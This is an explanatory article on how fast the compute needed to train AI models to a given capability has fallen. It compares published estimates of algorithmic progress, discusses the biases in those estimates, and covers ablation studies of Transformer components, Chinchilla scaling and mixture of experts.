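# Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI: how fast they come, what produces them and how to model their frequency and size

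## What does it mean for an AI algorithm to become more efficient?

Algorithmic efficiency in artificial intelligence measures how much computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Developers can improve a model by using more computation or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount, from a new design for the whole model to a faster way of moving numbers around inside a chip. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which summarises a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, defines an efficiency gain as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability. Researchers call this reduction over time algorithmic progress, and many include better training data in the term. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

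### How to count a language model's computation

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word, and a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

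The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest model in that study had 1.5 billion of them, and within two years several models had hundreds of billions.

Almost all of today's language models are variants of the Transformer. A Transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates each token's list using information from the lists for earlier tokens. For example, this step can add information about a noun to the list for a later "it" that refers to that noun. A feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps mostly multiply lists of numbers by large grids of parameters, so the amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate.

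Training starts from random parameters. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, then the training program compares the predictions with the actual tokens and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the predictions better. This process repeats many thousands of times. Pretraining is the long stage that uses general text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward the model for successful answers. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, with the parameters fixed.

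The loss measures a model's error in predicting text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) lists the loss of OpenAI's models, under the name log-perplexity, on a fixed body of the company's code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability on the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Small differences in loss can matter a great deal, since this modest rise accompanied the progress from the first ChatGPT to a model that does research mathematics.

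The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. When a Transformer processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. Training must also work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4N. With D training tokens, training compute therefore comes to

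C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Kaplan and colleagues left out the part of attention whose compute grows with the length of the text. It was small enough to ignore for the models and short texts they studied, but not for very long texts.

Two Google DeepMind models show how accurate the rule is. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The older Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth less than the 5.76 × 10²³ the paper reports. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing models whose training compute differs by factors of ten or a thousand.

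### The scaling curve, and what a better algorithm does to it

If a developer trains a series of models with the same method but increasing compute, and plots loss against compute on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line that slopes gently downwards. A formula fitted to such points is called a scaling law. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The line has to flatten eventually because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues includes a constant loss that no amount of compute removes.

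A better algorithm shifts the line to the left, so reaching each level of loss takes less compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, draws it this way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The size of the shift is the compute multiplier, the factor by which the improvement cuts the compute needed for the same performance.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines that a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. An improvement that makes training twice as efficient would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. A developer who kept the budget at $10 million would instead get the model that used to cost $20 million, which solves about 46% of the tasks on this curve. In practice, Amodei writes,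 companies choose the better model and spend more on training than before because each dollar achieves more.

The Chinchilla scaling result is a real example of an efficiency gain that required no new architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated that following the newer advice cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4, depending on the size of the model.

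Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the combined algorithmic gains since a reference date. If algorithms have improved fourfold since 2023, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ in 2023 terms. OpenAI compares the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, and both depend on a difficult choice about what to include. A single multiplier is enough only if improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some save proportionally more in larger runs. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also fits the definition badly. It greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce a given capability, but as Ho points out, it does not let a developer go beyond what the stronger model could already do, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to create that model.

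### Halving times, annual factors and logarithms

Studies report algorithmic progress either as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for fixed performance falls by half, or as a factor per year. To convert a halving time of h months:

annual factor = 2^(12/h).

Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, which is an annual factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months converts to 5.3× to 1.8× a year, with the larger factor first because a shorter halving time means faster progress. The halving time in months is h = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor), so a rate of 4× a year is a halving time of 6 months.

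| Halving time | Factor per year | Natural logarithm per year | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 0.52 | 4.8× |
| 12 months | 2× | 0.69 | 8× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 1.04 | 23× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1.39 | 64× |
| 4 months | 8× | 2.08 | 512× |

An improvement's jump size is the natural logarithm of its multiplier. Multipliers compound, so a 2× improvement and a 1.5× improvement together give 3× if they don't interfere with each other. Their jump sizes add, giving 0.69 + 0.41 = 1.10, which is the natural logarithm of 3. On the scaling plot, where the compute axis is logarithmic, each improvement is a step to the left, and the total shift is the sum of the steps. A forecaster can therefore model a stream of improvements with sums, which are much easier to handle than products.

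Ho and colleagues rely on the same property. They estimate separately how fast algorithmic progress has increased the effective number of parameters (N) and the effective amount of data (D). Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 (invented figures), effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

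### Four measures of efficiency

People who say that AI has become "ten times more efficient" may be talking about any of four quantities, and they can move separately.

The number of FLOP needed to reach a fixed loss is the efficiency measure described by the scaling curve. It does not depend on which chips are used or what they cost.

Wall-clock time is how long the training run lasts. It equals the FLOP divided by the number of chips, by each chip's peak speed, and by utilisation, the share of that peak which the program achieves. Suppose a run uses Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It lasts 17 days at 40% utilisation and a little over 11 days at 60%, with the same number of FLOP. This kind of saving is limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%.

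The cost of training is roughly the number of chip-hours times the price of a chip-hour. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 17-day run costs about $820,000 and the 11-day run about $540,000. If each chip ran as well as before, doubling the number of chips would halve the training time without changing the cost. OpenAI treats dollar cost as a looser guide to algorithmic progress than FLOP, because better hardware, higher utilisation and better cloud infrastructure also lower the cost.

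Price per answer is what a user pays to run the finished model. It depends on the model's size, the length of the answer and the seller's margin. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to process each token, and training it on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Running the model has therefore used as much compute as training it once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for Chinchilla is 4.2 trillion. A model can also need less compute to run without needing less to train. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher and performed better, but it is a quarter of the size, so it needs about a quarter as many FLOP to produce each token.

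Different improvements affect different measures of efficiency. A kernel is the low-level program that carries out an operation on a chip. A lower-precision format uses fewer bits to store the model's numbers or compute with them.

| Improvement | FLOP to a fixed loss | Wall-clock time | Money to train | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | About the same | Falls | Falls | Falls if inference uses the kernel too |
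| Lower-precision format | About the same; rises if rounding errors hurt learning | Falls on chips with fast hardware for the format | Falls | Falls if the model also runs in that format |
| Better architecture | Falls | Falls if chips run the new design well | Falls on the same condition | Depends on the new model's size and memory use |
| Better data | Falls | Falls | Falls, less what the data cost | Falls if a smaller model is now good enough |

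The condition on architecture matters because a design that needs half the FLOP of the old one, but runs at 20% utilisation instead of 40%, takes just as long to train and costs just as much.

The table also shows why published rates are hard to compare. Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention, a faster kernel for the attention step, among the innovations that have driven progress. But they estimate the rate from parameters, tokens and loss, and a kernel that does the same calculation in less time has almost no effect on those. Amodei counts running a model more efficiently on its hardware as a compute multiplier and measures the gain in dollars. Amodei's guess of about 4× a year and the 2.8× from Ho and colleagues are therefore estimates of somewhat different quantities.

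Models with the same pretraining loss can also differ in capability, now that so much training happens after pretraining, and efficiency estimates based on that loss miss the difference. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached a lower pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3.

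### Why forecasters need the number

Most quantitative forecasts of AI capability use effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability as Y = F(A × C), where C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and their product is effective compute. Y is the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. An error in the growth rate of A distorts the forecast as much as an equal error in the growth rate of C, and the error compounds. Over five years, algorithmic progress of 2× a year multiplies effective compute by 32, while 4× a year multiplies it by 1,024.

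Physical compute alone would be a poor substitute. According to Radar Digital, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. An outsider also can't infer A from the loss alone. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation, without saying how much each contributed.

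## How fast has the compute needed to train a given capability fallen?

The first widely cited measurement was for image recognition. In the 2020 study behind *AI and efficiency*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained later models and recorded how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012. By 2019 the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an improvement of about 1.7× a year, or a halving every 16 months. They also looked at machine translation, where a Transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, according to Ho and colleagues. That is almost 4× a year, so even direct comparisons from the same study give quite different rates.

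Retraining old and new models side by side is the cleanest way to measure progress, but it is too expensive for large language models, and nobody could realistically bring a 2012 network up to the level of a current chatbot. In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead fitted a formula based on scaling laws to published image-classification results to separate the effects of compute, data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, a 2.5× reduction per year, and that better algorithms explained between 25% and 70% of the improvement in performance. Most later estimates use some version of this method.

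These rates are high compared with those in older fields. According to research that Ho and colleagues review, better algorithms made solvers for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, about nine times faster between roughly 2001 and 2020, or about 12% faster each year.

### A scaling law that changes with the year

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical method to language models in 2024. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard test sets, Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. For 231 of the models, they found all the data the method needs, which are the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 of the 231.

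They started from the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which the loss is a constant plus a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for having too little data. The constant was hard to estimate from their results, so the version they preferred leaves it out:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β.

Next they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow with the publication date. If t is the number of years since a reference date, then

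N_eff = N × e^(n × t) and D_eff = D × e^(d × t).

A model published in year t then has the same loss as a model from the reference date that is e^(n × t) times as large and trained on e^(d × t) times as much data. The overall rate of algorithmic progress is n + d.

The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the missing model's loss. The version they chose allows A and B to differ between test sets but keeps the exponents and the rates of progress the same. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out losses.

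In the preprint, this version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The later NeurIPS paper gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 1.5× and 64× a year. The familiar figure of "about 3× a year" is therefore far more uncertain than people usually assume.

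The width has a simple cause. The published results show how much models improve per year at fixed compute and how much they improve when compute grows. To turn the yearly improvement into a compute saving, a researcher has to divide one by the other:

annual factor = e^(g / k),

where g is the yearly improvement at fixed compute and k is the improvement from multiplying compute by e, about 2.72. Suppose g is 0.3 and k is 0.2. The factor is e^1.5, or 4.5× a year. If k is really 0.15, it is e^2, or 7.4×. A modest error in the slope of the scaling curve becomes a large error in the rate, and every estimate below has this problem in some form.

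Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical training compute grew about a million-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, since no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They warn against assuming that a tiny model with every modern improvement would match a much larger old one. Some older techniques stop helping as models grow, and some newer ones may do little for small models.

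### From predicting text to general capability

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Benchmark scores are an alternative, but on most benchmarks the best models score close to 100% within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is 50% when the two numbers are equal, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the scale can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

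They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With that slope fixed, they calculated b for the other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the strongest ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

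The three generations give different estimates, however. The slopes from Llama and Llama 2 imply 5× and 4× a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The researchers could not explain the difference and kept Llama 3.1 because they had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three, the plausible range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50× a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyze the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a single test, the broad multiple-choice MMLU-Pro. They convert each score to log-odds and model it as a function of training compute, release period, developer and a residual. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. For the same compute and type of developer, models from the last period, which began in July 2024, score 0.69 higher than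 models from the first, which ended in September 2023. The gain in compute efficiency shared by the whole field is therefore 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5×.

The midpoints of those two periods are a little under 20 months apart, so 7.5× corresponds to roughly 3.5× a year if progress was steady. The regression doesn't show steady progress, however. The effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is 0.70, slightly higher than for the last one. The method is probably too coarse to date the improvements, though taken literally, its estimates mean that the whole shared gain came by the middle period.

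In the same regression, Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of the small developers that serve as the baseline, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times more efficiently. Even after accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th. That gap is equivalent to several years of average progress, so a trend line drawn through a handful of models is likely to depend heavily on which models are chosen.

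### Catching up is faster than leading

The compute needed for a given capability falls much faster for a developer matching an existing model than for a leading developer building the strongest model yet. The leading developer wants to know how much its next model will gain from better methods, rather than how little compute it would take to match an existing one.

Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP, had reached that score by January 2023. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. The data end 26 months after January 2023, so the compute required fell by at least 6× a year. If models from small developers are included, it fell by close to 8,000× in total, or at least 60× a year.

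This saving is overstated because the 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that Minitron 4B came from. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and then using distillation to restore its performance.

The highest published estimate, which is also of catch-up progress, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, he fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025 the compute required fell by 16× to 60× a year, including the gains from post-training.

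A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are widely seen as having used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If progress is measured from such a model, the next one to match it will look extremely efficient. The commenter expected that without these two models Scher's method would give rates similar to earlier work, but granted that capabilities first reached by brute force do need much less compute soon afterwards. The commenter objected to calling that the general rate of algorithmic progress. Separating the two seems right, because the first model to reach any level probably used more compute than it needed to, and some of the catch-up rate comes from eliminating that waste.

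Besides the strongest models, Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the models with the highest algorithmic quality b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and excluded distilled models. On this intermediate measure, the compute needed to train a given capability fell by about 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gave a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess is based on several kinds of evidence, and the interval contains nearly every central estimate in the table.

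| Study | Period | What fell | Factor per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | To 2022 | Compute for a given accuracy in image classification | 2.5× | 25–70% of gains due to algorithms |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× (95%, preprint) |
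| Mertens and colleagues | Oct 2022–Mar 2025 | Compute for a given MMLU-Pro score, shared gain only | About 3.5× (7.5× in total) | None given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | Training compute for a given capability, strongest models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | The same, most efficient models | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI (Scher) | 2023–2025 | Training compute to match an existing capability | 16× to 60× | The range is the estimate |
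| Anson Ho's best guess | February 2026 | Training compute for a given capability | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The newer estimates are higher, but that alone is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because they also include gains from post-training, and some measure catch-up rather than progress at the frontier.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Parker Whitfill has objected that the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest budgets, so a regression that compares rich and poor laboratories will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better algorithms. This objection applies to most studies of this kind.

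An invented example shows how this error makes algorithmic progress look slower than it is. Suppose that ten times more compute adds 10 points to a capability score, and that better algorithms add 5 points a year. The true rate of progress is then 10^(5/10), or 3.2× a year. Now suppose that in any given year a laboratory with ten times the average compute budget also has better algorithms, worth another 3 points. Across laboratories, ten times more compute then appears to add 13 points. If average compute budgets grow 4× a year, which is 0.6 of a tenfold increase, scores rise by 6 + 5 = 11 points a year. The regression attributes 13 × 0.6 = 7.8 of those points to compute and the remaining 3.2 to algorithms. The estimated rate is therefore 10^(3.2/13), or 1.8× a year instead of 3.2×. It is too low both because the yearly gain from algorithms is underestimated (3.2 points instead of 5) and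 because the effect of ten times more compute is overestimated (13 points instead of 10).

Ho and colleagues recognise a version of the problem, since better algorithms and larger scale arrived at the same time in their data and are hard to separate. The steep fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026 may be a recent case. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the fall came from both two years of accumulated research and a delayed increase in pretraining compute.

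The Rosetta Stone method avoids most of this bias by taking the slope from models that share a recipe, and it does give a faster rate than the 2024 study. Mertens and colleagues reduce the bias by giving each developer its own level of efficiency. But that level is fixed for the whole period, so it doesn't account for a laboratory whose algorithms improve as its budget grows. Experiments that train models with and without particular innovations, such as those at MIT, avoid the bias altogether but cover fewer innovations.

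Random errors in the compute figures have the opposite effect. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, so researchers rely on outside estimates. Random errors in these estimates make the relationship between compute and capability look weaker than it is, which lowers the estimate of k and inflates the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

The errors may not be random, though. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the newest models in particular, they will credit compute with progress that came from algorithms. For example, Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but concluded after Kaplan's article that several of them were probably below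 10²⁶ (discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026).

Small samples are a further weakness. Each of the three Llama slopes is based on only four models. When Ho and colleagues refitted their formula without Transformers, the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval became wide enough to include the possibility that algorithms were getting worse.

Splitting the data of Mertens and colleagues by model size has an even larger effect. They ran separate regressions for the 61 smaller and the 61 larger models from major developers. Putting those coefficients through their formula gives a shared gain of 1.7× for the smaller models and 51× for the larger ones, so the headline 7.5× for the same period averages over very different results. Larger models may really have gained more. But their slope is also less than half as steep (0.47 against 1.10), which is what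 unreliable compute figures would produce.

Developers can also train for the test by adding material that resembles MMLU-Pro questions to their training data. This raises the score with little extra compute, so the model counts as efficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and found a shared gain of 11× instead of 7.5×. The gap between the most and least efficient models, after accounting for developer and date, grew from 41× to 186×. They suggest that some developers had concentrated on mathematics. The Rosetta Stone scale should be less affected, because a company would have to target many benchmarks at once, but its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

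Finally, estimates based on capability, unlike those based on pretraining loss, include gains from training done after pretraining. If the compute figures cover only pretraining, gains from the extra compute used for reinforcement learning look like algorithmic progress. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute is compute that has moved to inference.

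### Did compute or algorithms contribute more?

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Kaplan, drawing on Anthropic's internal data, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which contradicts Mertens and colleagues if both claims are about the same thing.

The case for compute rests largely on a comparison of two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of the data, used 10^23.9 FLOP and scored 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period, used an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP and scored 85%. Compute grew almost 5,000-fold between them, and the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes a rise of 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the difference between the two companies. It then subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient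 by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

Starting from Llama 2 70B exaggerates the growth in compute, because it was not the strongest model of its time. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in March 2023. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace it would have grown about 9× in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, not 5,000×. Most of the difference comes from comparing a mid-sized open model with one of the largest commercial ones. If compute grows 4× a year and shared algorithmic progress is 3.5×, the two contribute almost equally.

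The Rosetta Stone results support the same conclusion. The strongest models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and algorithmic progress at fixed compute accounted for about 0.3 units, a little over half of the gain.

The end point is also doubtful, because the figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. If the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is roughly right, the record-setting Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used less than a fortieth as much compute as GPT-4.5, which means that algorithms improved very quickly. If the estimate is far too high, compute grew by much less than 5,000-fold. Had GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP, the same regression coefficients would attribute about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or two thirds, to compute. Both possibilities weaken the claim that compute explains nearly everything. Post-training compute can't explain the Claude results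 either, because Anthropic's figure includes it, as backslashN notes. However, the limit applies to most of the year's Claude models, and Nesov points out that the very largest may have exceeded it.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, and compute remained the largest factor. But their data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models because they lacked figures on how much compute those models use while answering. When they included these models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Kaplan's statement covers the period when reinforcement learning became a major source of improvement, so some of the disagreement comes from looking at different years and different kinds of model.

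Some algorithmic improvements also have no single correct share of the total gain, because they help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that cuts the compute needed by 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer adopts this design and also moves from the smaller scale to the larger. If we count the design first, the algorithm contributes 1.1× and the rest of the gain is attributed to compute. If we count the added compute first, the algorithm contributes 4×. Shapley values average the two orders on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2.1×. This is a reasonable convention, but the developer needed both changes to get the full gain.

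Compute also helps to produce the algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This can be true even if algorithms have driven most recent progress, because laboratories need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The regressions include only the compute that went into each finished model. If a laboratory's supply of chips stopped growing, it would lose the benefit of larger training runs and would probably also find better algorithms more slowly.

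## Did many small inventions or a few large ones produce the training gains?

Trend estimates like the 22,000-fold gain reported by Ho and colleagues combine all improvements. To find out which inventions mattered, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT retrained small models with and without them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the gain up to 2023. Most of the other inventions they tested have compute multipliers below 2×.

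### What each invention saves

An ablation removes one component of a system, or swaps it for an older one, to see how much worse the system gets. The MIT group did this with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Moved from after each step to before it | 1.87× |
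| Optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Positional encoding, which supplies the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function in the feed-forward step | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalisation | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage | Several common schedules | Under 1.05× |

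If these improvements were independent, their combined gain would equal the product of their separate gains. The group tested this by building a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, positional encoding and schedule. By that rule, the modern Transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The predicted gain was 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

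These two pieces of evidence are not independent. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 leaves about 6× for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, as does dividing 7.9 by 1.33, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes. The researchers compare the problem to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

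The size of the interaction is uncertain. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give 1.33×, but individual training runs give 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues reach a gain of only about 76× for small models, even after adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers. That is less than a hundredth of the 22,000× they were trying to explain, so they tested whether some inventions save more at larger scales.

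An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to keep everything it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. The group trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

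The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4. The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on scale, and no single multiplier describes it. At equal fitted loss, the compute the LSTM needs grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so the multiplier grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 2.4.

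The gains from the newer components barely depended on scale. The Retro Transformer had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, and changing the optimiser made little difference to the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these improvements as scale-invariant. However, if the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the efficiency gain from the newer components would roughly double between 10¹⁵ FLOP and the 10²² FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023.

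### Chinchilla and mixture of experts

The Chinchilla result also depends on scale, but for a different reason. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. Following that advice left large models with too little data, and the waste grew with the size of the training run.

In the MIT paper's formulas, the saving comes from training a smaller model on more data. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older advice is to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. In the loss formula by Hoffmann and colleagues, the penalty for having too few parameters is then 0.09, while the penalty for having too little data is 0.43. A model with 3.2 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens has penalties of 0.24 and 0.29. Its loss is about the same, but training takes only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a saving of 3.7×. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the same formulas give a saving of only 1.2×,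 because the two recommendations are nearly the same at that scale.

This calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice until the newer advice appeared. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which advice the developers followed, so the 3.7× is a theoretical saving rather than a measured historical one.

Mixture of experts is the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues at MIT included without testing. It replaces each feed-forward step with many smaller ones, called experts, and a routing network that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store far more parameters than it uses for any one token, and training compute depends mainly on the number it uses. The group estimated the gain at 2× at every scale, based on earlier comparisons.

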